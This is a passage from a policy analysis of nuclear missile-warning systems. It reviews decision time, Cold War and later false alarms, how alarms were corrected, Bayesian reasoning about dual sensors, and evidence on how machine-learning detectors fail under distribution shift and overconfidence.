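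### Does AI add minutes or take them away?

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that well-designed AI tools could present the relevant information sooner, giving leaders longer to decide. Hays adds that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more people. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), AI might also reduce false alarms and missed launches at the same time, which changing the alarm threshold can't do.

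On Blair's timings, though, the gain is small, because software could save at most the three minutes between the satellite's detection and the first report. It can't make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon, and people would still need to get the president on the line. If the president got all three minutes, the time to deliberate would increase from seven minutes to ten. That would help, but the extra minutes would come before the radars reported, when there was the least evidence.

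AI may be more useful for noticing errors. Agahi suggests that software could pick out unusual sensor readings and tell operators that a sensor has failed. A crew that learns this at minute 3 instead of minute 15 gains far more than it could from faster sorting.

The opposing argument is that armed forces would use the time to act sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race in military AI will leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and says states might delegate nuclear launches to machines. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how this could happen. Autonomous systems speed up conventional fighting, and a nuclear state begins to fear that it could lose its weapons before it can react. It responds by raising its alert level, automating more of the launch process or giving field commanders launch authority in advance. The same paper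 says better surveillance could instead reassure leaders that no surprise attack was coming.

Software can't shorten a missile's flight, so there is little reason to fear that it will leave officials less time to decide once a missile is in the air. The deadline stays the same unless officials choose to act sooner, which they might. General Lee Butler, who commanded US strategic forces as the Cold War ended, described "a system structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch" (quoted in Blair, 2014). The Institute for Defense Analyses disputes that this is true now, saying that a launch is possible but not the presumed outcome, and that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Butler knew the older system from the inside, and the institute interviewed people who know the newer one. Neither account involves AI, and there are no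 public trials of how leaders use time saved by software.

The rule that both satellites and radars must detect an attack already protects some of the time AI might save. Faster sorting of satellite data can't by itself bring forward a launch that has to wait for radar. If AI does save time, keeping that rule probably matters more than any general promise of human control. But radar would be late to confirm an attack by an orbital weapon, which would give officials a reason to relax the rule.

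The argument for compression is stronger before anyone has launched. The Institute for Defense Analyses recommends better warning of an enemy's preparations, which could give leaders hours to consult instead of minutes, and AI might well help find the signs. But the same study considers cases in which the United States would strike an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used, based on intelligence that the institute expects to be "far more ambiguous" than a detected launch. A government might therefore respond to a prediction by attacking first instead of using the extra time to consult. An error at that stage would also be harder to correct, because radar cannot confirm what an enemy intends to do.

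Using saved time to act faster isn't always bad. When Space Force crews cut their processing time between Iran's two attacks in 2024, earlier warning let people take shelter sooner, and people can leave a shelter if the warning is wrong. Shooting and bombing can't be undone. Agahi reports that AI greatly reduced the time US forces needed for targeting in the 2026 war against Iran, and warns against acting on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence, citing the strike on an elementary school in Minab that killed more than 150 people. The faster process doesn't prove that haste caused that strike, but it does show that armed forces can use saved time to attack faster even when mistakes are permanent.

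### Making retaliation wait for proof

The surest way to lengthen *T* is to retaliate only after an attack has landed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that absorbing a strike and responding with the surviving forces would give leaders more time and make retaliation for a false alarm less likely, although any nuclear explosion on American territory would be a catastrophe.

Falcone and colleagues favour a version that James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander, proposed under the name "decide under attack". On receiving a warning, the president could order some or all forces to strike after a delay. If the warning proves false, the president cancels the order. If the warning proves real and the president dies or loses contact, the forces carry out the order. A president who knows that the forces can still carry out the order in that case has less reason to rush.

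If the delay is an hour, it would be clear by about minute 30 that an alarm was false, because no warheads would have arrived. That leaves half an hour to send a cancellation that needs perhaps five minutes, so there is ample time. In a real attack, however, the silo missiles would still be in the ground when the warheads arrived.

The main objection to giving up prompt launch is that silos can't move, so an enemy could destroy the missiles on the ground. The Institute for Defense Analyses advises against giving it up for this reason, and because an enemy confident of success might be more tempted to attack. It also worries about a president who fears that the command system won't survive. Leaders are easier to hit than missiles. Wright and Fetter estimate that an attacker could target the American leadership and its main command posts with as few as five warheads, or ten to allow for failures.

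Falcone and colleagues answer the point about silos with simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which hundreds of silo missiles would probably survive a first strike. The Institute for Defense Analyses calls submarines on patrol highly survivable, and it calls the massive attack that would create pressure to launch quickly "extremely unlikely". On that evidence, the United States would lose part of one force in a rare case by waiting. Waiting would also prevent a false alarm from triggering the launch of silo missiles, the only part of the arsenal that could be released before the alarm was shown to be false. The institute's reply depends on how an adversary would think, which is harder to test, and it admits that many of its conclusions are subjective.

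A delayed order takes effect unless the president cancels it, whereas launch on warning requires the president to order a strike. A false alarm combined with a communications failure could therefore start a war under a delayed order. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that other channels would still work, because no real attack would have damaged them. However, they also expect attackers to forge warnings by hacking, and a group able to do that might attack the communications too. Crews could guard against this by treating the order as void unless they had evidence of a nuclear explosion, but that would add another sensor that could fail.

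Wright and Fetter suggest a simpler protection: placing a presidential successor somewhere secure during a crisis, with a briefing on response options prepared in advance. The president could then wait for proof, and a living person would still have the authority to call off a response. This plan depends on officials recognising the crisis early enough to move someone.

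## How are false missile warnings caught and withdrawn?

American and Soviet officers caught several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, most of them within minutes. All the well-documented cases involved radars, satellites and rule-based software, so they can't show how quickly people would catch a learned model's mistake. But they are still the best evidence of which checks work and how a correction can go wrong.

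### Cancelling a report

US Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, SI 534-16, set rules for withdrawing a false theatre warning. In the passages that Hayes quotes, a unit that has released a false report must immediately cancel it by data message. It must also open the conference call on which it announces launches and cancel the report by voice. If it has reported one missile under two track numbers, it cancels one of the messages and confirms the missile on the call.

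The data message presumably goes to every machine that received the false track, while the call reaches people who may no longer be looking at a screen. When someone doesn't answer the roll call, the caller says "Nothing heard", moves on and normally tries another line. Strategic Command expects that some users won't answer in a real event, because they may have more urgent work. *P* in the time condition, the time it takes to pass on a correction, is therefore likely to be longest for people already acting on the false report.

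The Missile Warning Center decides whether a theatre report is real or false. It gives users a "worst case" picture and points out any information it knows to be wrong, so a doubtful report tends to stand until someone disproves it.

If a fault keeps producing false reports, the crew may shut off its dissemination systems until the fault is fixed, which also blocks any true reports from the unit. Units must immediately tell the Missile Warning Center about any outage they expect to last more than two minutes, and the centre tells the affected commands.

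In a crisis, the instruction allows a site commander to drop the two-action rule for releasing messages. Crews would then probably have to cancel more accidental messages, just when listeners are least likely to answer the call.

### From a detection to a conference

Strategic warnings go through a series of conferences, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) described in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked the two US senators to investigate after two false alarms in one week. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the main command posts evaluate a detection. If NORAD's commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and can order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would add the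 president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980, when the senators reported.

NORAD's figures for seven years of the Cold War, which Hayes reprints from a 1985 thesis, show roughly how many alarms ended at each stage.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
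| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Duty officers met 999 times to evaluate a possible threat, or about once every two and a half days, and only six cases went further. Many of the 999 probably began with a real launch that threatened nobody, such as a Soviet test, so the figures don't give a rate of false alarms in the strict sense. But they suggest that the officers had a great deal of practice at dismissing alarms.

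Even the count of six cases varies by source. The senators list four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980, as NORAD does. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists five, because it includes a repeat of the June 1980 alarm three days after the first. Real objects triggered two of the four conferences on the shorter list. In October 1979 a falling rocket body registered as a missile on a radar in Oregon, and in March 1980 one of four missiles that Soviet forces fired in training seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

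### What a second kind of sensor adds

The main technical check on a strategic warning is dual phenomenology, the use of two kinds of sensor that detect different physical signals. It works because a reflection that resembles a rocket's exhaust in satellite data will not usually produce a radar echo on a missile's path. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the value of the second sensor.

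Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, the satellites and the radars each detect 99 per cent of attacks, and each kind of sensor raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand.

In a million days, which is about 2,700 years, there would be one attack and about 1,000 false alarms from the satellites. If the satellites raise an alarm today, the probability that it is real is therefore about one in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

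P(attack given an alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the probability of an attack before the alarm, *d* is the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and *f* is its daily rate of false alarms. A sensor that is right on 999 quiet days out of 1,000 will still be wrong almost every time it reports an attack.

Suppose the radars also raise an alarm on the same day. If the two kinds of false alarm are independent, both will occur on one day in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). A million days would then contain about one attack and one double false alarm, so a double alarm is about 50 per cent likely to be real. That is 500 times the likelihood after the first alarm alone.

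The second sensor is more useful when it detects nothing. If the satellites report an attack and the radars, which would detect 99 per cent of attacks, find nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about one in 100,000. This check works only once a missile would have risen into the radars' view, and only if a radar covers the right area. According to Hayes, Strategic Command rates a type of sensor "green" if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, so even the best rating can leave a quarter of the area uncovered, where detecting nothing is no evidence against an attack.

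### The same alarm in a crisis

The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the warning, which no sensor measures. Suppose two nuclear states are close to war and an officer estimates the chance of an attack today at one in a thousand.

| Evidence | Ordinary day, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 | Crisis, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
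| One raises an alarm, the other finds nothing | 0.001% | 1% |
| Both raise an alarm, independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Both raise an alarm, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1% | 91% |

A single alarm that would almost certainly be false on an ordinary day is as likely to be true as false in the crisis, although the sensor and its reading are the same. An officer is right to believe it more readily then, if the one-in-a-thousand figure is sound. But that figure is a guess, and two officers looking at the same screen may reasonably guess differently. A crisis may also bring more missile tests, exercises and jamming. If these made false alarms ten times as common, a single alarm would be only about 9 per cent likely to be real.

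People who dismiss an alarm because an attack seems unlikely will also be slow to believe a real surprise attack.

### When two checks share a cause

The last row of the table concerns common-cause error, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a fault in a computer that handles both satellite and radar data. Double false alarms would then occur on about one day in 10,000, or 100 times in a million days, against one real attack. The probability that a double alarm was real would fall from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent.

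Staff can rule out most coincidences between independent errors by checking that the two reports match. If the alarms must come within half an hour of each other, independent errors will coincide about 24 times less often, and a double alarm will be about 96 per cent likely to be real. A shared fault may well produce both reports at once, though, in which case the stricter test does not help and a double alarm is still only about 1 per cent likely to be real. Designers therefore gain more from removing shared causes of error than from slightly improving either sensor.

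On 25 December 1982, radio noise from the Sun led to warnings from two Soviet radar sites, at Sevastopol on the Black Sea and Balkhash in Kazakhstan. The sites were hundreds of miles apart, but the noise affected both because they relied on the same physics. Communication links can also fail together. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, all the links between NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, failed at the same time on the night of 24 November 1961. In a crisis, officers might have taken the silence as a sign of attack.

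Satellites and radars still rely on different physics, but their data pass through shared computers and networks. Sensor fusion combines the data earlier, so it matters whether staff can still see each sensor's own report.

### What exposed five false alarms

The five best-known cases had five different causes, and dual phenomenology in the strict sense explains few of the corrections.

| Case | Cause | What exposed the error | Time to correction |
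|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, Greenland, October 1960 | Echoes from the rising Moon | No predicted impact areas; the Soviet leader was in New York | Uncertain, but before any retaliation |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data in the live computers | Sensor sites had detected nothing | About six minutes |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Faulty chip | Direct sensor data showed no missiles; displays disagreed | Minutes to recognise, longer to close |
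| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Sunlight and software | Visual picture showed no launch | Probably minutes |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | A real research rocket | Probably its path | Uncertain |

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule detected the Moon and indicated a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). Ahuja (2013), in *Man and Machine*, quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie on what happened next at NORAD. The display map should have shown ellipses around the predicted targets, but none appeared, and the indicator of minutes to impact was blank. NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, knew that the radar had been running for only four days and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. He thought an attack on the United States very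 unlikely while Khrushchev was there.

The engineers had designed the radar to find objects up to 3,000 miles away and had not allowed for the Moon. A radar works out distance from the delay of the echo. An echo takes about a thirtieth of a second to return from 3,000 miles, but more than two and a half seconds from the Moon, by which time the radar has sent many more pulses. The computer probably matched the late echoes to recent pulses and so calculated a much shorter distance.

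Slemon's reasoning is close to the calculation above. The 99.9 per cent figure may have meant only that chance would rarely produce such a reading, in which case an attack could still have been very unlikely. Khrushchev's visit made an attack even less likely to begin with, and the radar's age made a mistake more likely.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts how, on 9 November 1979, American missile crews underground on the Great Plains received warning of a massive Soviet strike and strapped themselves into their chairs. Someone had fed a test scenario into the computers that NORAD was using for live warning. The sensor sites had detected nothing, so checking with them could show that the warning was false. The alarm lasted six minutes, during which ten interceptor aircraft took off from three bases, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent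 Chip*.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the error to routine testing on an overworked computer system. NORAD responded by building a separate $16 million test centre so that engineers would no longer test software on the live system. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur.

Soviet forces made nearly the same mistake in January 1978, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the main computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. Warning of a simulated attack from China reached every command centre up to the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre withdrew it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. Dual phenomenology offers little protection against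 test data, since a realistic exercise can simulate both kinds of sensor. People need another way to check the sensors, or someone who can tell them a test is under way.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska indicated that submarines had fired two missiles at the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose. Staff called NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because bombers have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. The display cleared, then indicated a launch of land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display indicated a launch from submarines.

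Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The sensors had not detected any missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The fault was in NORAD's communications equipment, not in the sensors or the computers that analysed their data. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the numbers of attacking missiles. A faulty circuit randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's staff couldn't see the error because they had no display of the messages they were sending.

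Having two kinds of sensor could not have prevented this error, because the false numbers came from neither. The command posts found the error because the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four of them, as well as through NORAD, so they could check the numbers against the direct data.

Closing the incident took longer than recognising that the warning was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered protective steps, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no missiles were coming. According to a log of the night published by the National Security Archive, the conference seems to have ended about half an hour after the first alarm.

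The repair caused another alarm. Engineers looking for the fault ran the live system in the same configuration again, and on 6 June it produced the same false attack. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer, and later made these changes:

- The line-check message no longer had the format of an attack warning.
- Software compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.
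- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending.
- Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Previously, any indication of attack had been enough.

GAO adds that warnings could now go out only if NORAD's commander released them. These repairs were sensible, but they addressed known faults. In 1985, GAO reported that false events "have not stopped" and that NORAD's software was still difficult to change.

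Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, since people had caught the machines' errors. But the command posts had seemed confused after agreeing that the data were false. The senators asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first, and there is no answer in the public record.

On 26 September 1983, sunlight caused a computer at the Soviet satellite control centre near Moscow to indicate a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. However, operators could also look at the picture from the satellites' sensors, and they saw no launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more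 missiles, and knew that the system was new and had raised false alarms before.

An investigation found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The visual picture came from the same satellites, but it was still a useful check because the error was in the computer's processing, which people could bypass by looking at the picture.

Podvig considers the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerated. The first alarm probably went automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly, and nothing suggests that officers there were about to treat it as real. Even if they had, the most they could have done was issue a preliminary command, which would have let a launch order reach the missiles but was not itself an order to launch. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

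Podvig's account of the procedures is persuasive, though he acknowledges that almost no documents are public and that most of the history comes from memoirs and interviews. It also describes an older policy. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in its published doctrine to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data of a ballistic missile launch. Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed, but if it has, fewer people would be able to stop a false alarm, and they would have less time to do so.

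On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, heading towards the North Pole, and a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. The detection was correct, and the error was treating the rocket as a possible attack. It is less clear what corrected this error, though the rocket's path would eventually have shown that it was not coming down on Russia.

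President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal through which Russian leaders would authorise a strike. Podvig doubts it. No independent source confirmed that anyone had activated the terminals, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The episode is therefore better evidence that notification failed than that war was near.

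### Was the Soviet system ready?

The Soviet satellites went on duty with serious known problems. Podvig's 2002 history, *Russian Early-Warning System*, dates their limited operations to 1978 and their full combat duty to 1982. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried a charge that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed this way before engineers removed the charge in 1983. Software problems also continued after the system went on duty.

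The false alarm came about nine months after the armed forces formally accepted the system. The software could not handle reflected sunlight, which heat-detecting satellites were bound to encounter, so it is fair to say that the system was not ready. It is harder to show that officials rushed it into service, because the programme had been running since the early 1970s and no public document records that they knew about this fault.

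It helped that the machines were new, because this was partly why both Slemon and Petrov distrusted them. Podvig thinks that Soviet commanders generally understood how unreliable their warning system was, and were therefore unlikely to take an irreversible step on the basis of its warnings. A better system would raise fewer false alarms, but its operators might be less inclined to doubt the ones that remained, which is a form of automation bias.

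### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

A public alert can be harder to withdraw than a military one. On 13 January 2018, during a drill, a state employee in Hawaii sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the islands, with the words "this is not a drill". Military officials knew within minutes that there was no missile, but the state's emergency agency had no procedure ready for withdrawing a false alert and took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

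For the time condition, *N* was a few minutes and *P* was more than half an hour, so a missile from North Korea would have landed before the correction arrived. The alert only told people to take shelter, and they could undo most of that, although frightened people can hurt themselves in the meantime. According to an expert quoted by Gulf News, the alert never reached the military chain of command or government decision-makers, so it was less dangerous than the NORAD alarms. A rule like Strategic Command's, which requires the unit that made the mistake to cancel it immediately over the same channels, would have shortened the delay at almost no cost.

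### Hearing it from the other side

A state knows more about its own rocket launches, including whether one happened, than any foreign sensor can detect. It can share that information in a notice before a launch or over a hotline afterwards.

Advance notice of a launch lowers the initial probability that a detected rocket is an attack. If Russian radar crews know that Norway will launch a research rocket towards the pole, they have little reason to suspect an attack when a rocket takes off from that place on that path. Norway announced its 1995 launch, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. The rocket was also much bigger than any Norway had launched from the site before. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

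The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and area of impact. When Russia suspended its part in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. The agreement would not have covered a Norwegian research rocket, and it does not help with false alarms that occur without a launch, such as those in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

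To check some warnings, a government has to ask the other side. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement, each side promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. In principle, a Soviet officer with a suspicious signal could have learned within minutes that the Americans had launched nothing.

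A state's denial that it has launched an attack is weak evidence, because an attacker would deny it too. A hotline call is more convincing when the caller offers something the other side can check, such as the position of its own submarines or an invitation to watch its bombers stay on the ground. Hotlines are also more useful when a state has launched something by mistake and wants to explain. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and publicly acknowledged it only two days later. The missile carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

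Even when a call is prompt, the people at each end need to understand how the other side's warnings work. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States that Soviet procedures relied on delayed retaliation. Hayes finds that the vocabulary of SI 534-16 is unfamiliar even to allies, and proposes that nuclear states share their warning procedures. An officer who knew what a foreign crew does with an unconfirmed alarm could better judge how much time there was to correct it.

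## Does machine learning make a wrong warning easier or harder to catch?

Officers caught the false alarms of the Cold War by comparing the output of rule-based software with other information. A learned model would probably make fewer of the familiar mistakes, such as taking sunlight for a rocket. Its remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to catch, because they can come with high confidence scores and because the software may already have merged the evidence that would expose them. No armed force has published error rates for a learned model in missile warning, so outsiders have to extrapolate from open research on infrared cameras, weather satellites, robots and medical images.

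### What a learned classifier can do better

A fixed rule compares a hot spot with one threshold or a few. A learned classifier can weigh many features together, such as how the brightness rises, how the spot moves and where the Sun is. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (2021) describes civil software for a problem close to the one that caused the Soviet system's false alarm in 1983. It searches data from the lightning detectors on two American weather satellites for bolides, which are large meteors that explode in the atmosphere. Reflected sunlight causes false detections, so the software calculates where the reflection should appear and gives the classifier each candidate's distance from that point. A programmer could write a rule using the same distance, but the advantage of learning is that training determines how much weight the distance gets relative to all the other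 features.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, compared how well hand-designed filters and learned detectors find distant objects that fill only a few pixels of an infrared image. They used three public collections of 427, 1,327 and 1,000 images, trained the learned detectors on two and tested them on the third. The table gives the share of targets found and the number of false-alarm pixels per million for a filter that measures local contrast, a standard learned detector called MSHNet, and a version of MSHNet that the researchers modified to cope better with unfamiliar images.

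| Test images | Contrast filter | Learned detector | Modified detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA-SIRST | 91% found, 26 false | 95% found, 15 false | 97% found, 2 false |
| NUDT-SIRST | 59% found, 186 false | 78% found, 38 false | 83% found, 32 false |
| IRSTD-1K | 79% found, 136 false | 87% found, 112 false | 90% found, 42 false |

The learned detector found more targets than the filter and raised fewer false alarms in all three tests, though it had not been trained on images from the test collection. On IRSTD-1K, three other learned detectors also found more targets than the filter but raised more false alarms.

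Learned models also work well with physical models. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a method for finding plumes of gas such as methane in satellite data, where a conventional filter alone raised too many false alarms. A learned model proposes candidates, and a physical model of how the gas absorbs light then scores them. The combination far outperformed learning alone. In two years of data, it found 157 methane releases that earlier searches had missed.

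Agahi's suggestion that software could flag a faulty sensor has some support from robotics. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes software that estimates how reliable a robot's camera is at each moment and weights its images accordingly. When sensors failed, the software's score for recognising the surroundings fell by 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for a leading alternative.

### Many launches, no attacks

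Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London research institute Chatham House, that there is little data from nuclear crises, so a model trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

The shortage of data matters more for some tasks than for others. If crews at Buckley see six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, as in the estimate Hayes found, the Space Force collects data on thousands of real launches a year. That is probably enough to train a model to recognise a rocket's exhaust. But nobody has data from a large nuclear attack, with hundreds of launches at once, jamming and an enemy's best decoys. There is therefore much better reason to trust a learned model to detect launches than to sort warheads from decoys or judge whether a group of launches is an attack.

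Engineers fill the gap with test launches and simulations. Test launches use the engineers' own missiles and their guess at the enemy's decoys, while simulations contain whatever the programmers assumed. If a simulation shows every launch against a clear background, the model may learn to identify launches by the clear background. Testing it in the same simulation would not expose the mistake, because the background would be clear there too.

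Repeated tuning adds another risk, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). In its hypothetical example, engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but check and adjust it only in temperate Europe. The weapon may then perform badly in the tropics, even though the training data included them. This position paper reports no experiment, but open tests of infrared detectors show a similar effect.

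### The same detector on new images

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training or test data and the data it receives in use. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, measured its effect by retraining 14 detectors under identical settings. Using the same three image collections as Fu and colleagues, they trained each detector on one collection at a time and tested it on all three.

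One of the 14, MSHNet, found 93 per cent of the targets when it was trained and tested on the same collection, with 11.5 false-alarm pixels per million. Versions trained on the other two collections found nearly as many targets, 89 and 90 per cent, but their false-alarm pixels rose to 44.5 and 104.7 per million. Each image had 65,536 pixels, so the average rose from less than one false pixel per image to about three and about seven. Another detector, SeRankDet, found slightly more targets after training on a different collection, but its false-alarm pixels rose fifteenfold, so an engineer who checked only the detection rate would have missed the problem.

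Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) found larger failures in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* Working at the German Aerospace Center, they trained five copies of one detector on different sets of thermal video of drones, then tested every copy on every set. On one large set, 3 per cent of the reports from the copy trained on it were false, compared with up to 76 per cent for copies trained on other sets. Only 14 per cent of the reports from a copy trained on video from Hamburg were false, but it missed 89 per cent of the drones. On another set, the copy trained on the large set missed 99.9 per cent of the drones, and 98 per cent of its reports were false. Part of the reason may be that this last set used false colours while the training video was in shades of grey.

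Changing the camera could make a drone detector much less accurate. Two cameras filmed the same flights, and a detector trained on video from the first worked almost as well on the second camera's video as a detector trained on that video. But a detector trained on the second camera's video had a standard accuracy score of only 0.46 on the first camera's video, against 0.69 for a detector trained on it. In one sequence the detector lost a drone after an abrupt change in contrast, although the drone was still visible. It also mistook aircraft, and in one case the letters of the camera's on-screen display, for drones.

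These numbers don't apply to a missile warning satellite. The open collections are small, and their images were taken with ordinary cameras, processed in undocumented ways and labelled inconsistently, which the German researchers blame for part of the failure. An armed force knows its sensors, can record how it processes their data and can follow an object over many images instead of judging each one alone. Even the home-trained drone detectors missed more than 40 per cent of their targets, which a warning service would not accept.

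The experiments show that a detector's good results on familiar data are a poor guide to how it will behave on unfamiliar data, including whether its errors will be missed targets or false alarms. Armed forces can't entirely avoid unfamiliar data, because they replace satellites and their enemies build new missiles. The bolide software needed a separately trained classifier for each of its two weather satellites, because one had a lower detection threshold and they viewed different oceans, which produced different reflections.

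### Why the confidence score stays high

Many models give high scores to unfamiliar objects, which makes their errors harder to find than if the scores were low. A toy example with invented numbers shows why models do this.

Suppose a model judges flashes only by brightness, *x*. In the training data, harmless glints have a brightness between 2 and 4 and launches between 6 and 8. Training produces the score *s* = 2(*x* − 5), which the model turns into a probability of a launch with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A launch of brightness 7 scores 4, or 98 per cent. A freak reflection of brightness 15 scores 20, or 99.9999998 per cent. The probability keeps rising as a flash gets further above the boundary between glints and launches, even when the flash is far brighter than any example in the training data.

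Engineers often correct overconfident models by dividing every score by a constant chosen using familiar data. Halving the score of the freak reflection would still leave the model 99.995 per cent confident. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that such corrections fell short once the data shifted. Ensembles, which combine the answers of several separately trained models, stayed better calibrated. Their members tend to agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere.

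Real networks use many more features, but they still reduce them to one number. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) examines a network that represents each photograph as 768 numbers before choosing a label. A small change in 767 of the 768 directions has almost no effect on the confidence score, so a photograph can be odd in many ways without lowering it. Shin and Kim added to this score a check on whether the neglected part of the representation resembled the training photographs with the same label. In 382 of 385 tests across five networks, on data that differed from the training data, the combined score separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the ordinary score. But the gains could be small. In a controlled comparison of two versions of one network, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose by 0.42 percentage points for the weaker version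 and 0.08 for the stronger.

*Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for 2D XRD Interpretation Using Simulated and Experimental Data* (2026) describes a test of models that read X-ray patterns from crystals. Researchers gave the models pure noise, and patterns from a material outside the categories they had learned. At the chosen threshold, an ordinary network accepted all of these inputs as valid, while two versions that estimated their own uncertainty accepted none. However, noise and an unfamiliar material are easier to reject than a reflection that looks almost like a launch. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, warn that unknown objects resembling a known category are the ones that receive unjustifiably high confidence.

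How unfamiliar an input looks doesn't reliably predict whether it will be flagged, either. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 methods of spotting unfamiliar inputs on medical and industrial images. In one test, a model had learned to classify skin lesions, which are reddish, and the unfamiliar images had ink marks on them. One widely used method was much better at flagging red ink than black ink, although black ink looks less like anything in the training data. The researchers attribute this to the wide variation in colour among the training images, since methods of this kind give less weight to features that vary a lot. Most of the 40 methods did worse when the mark did not resemble what the model was looking for. A warning system could have the same weakness, flagging unfamiliar plumes but missing other unfamiliar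 objects.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal which models have these weaknesses. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training, and found that accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well researchers could detect unfamiliar ones.

### Deception, and reasons that nobody can read

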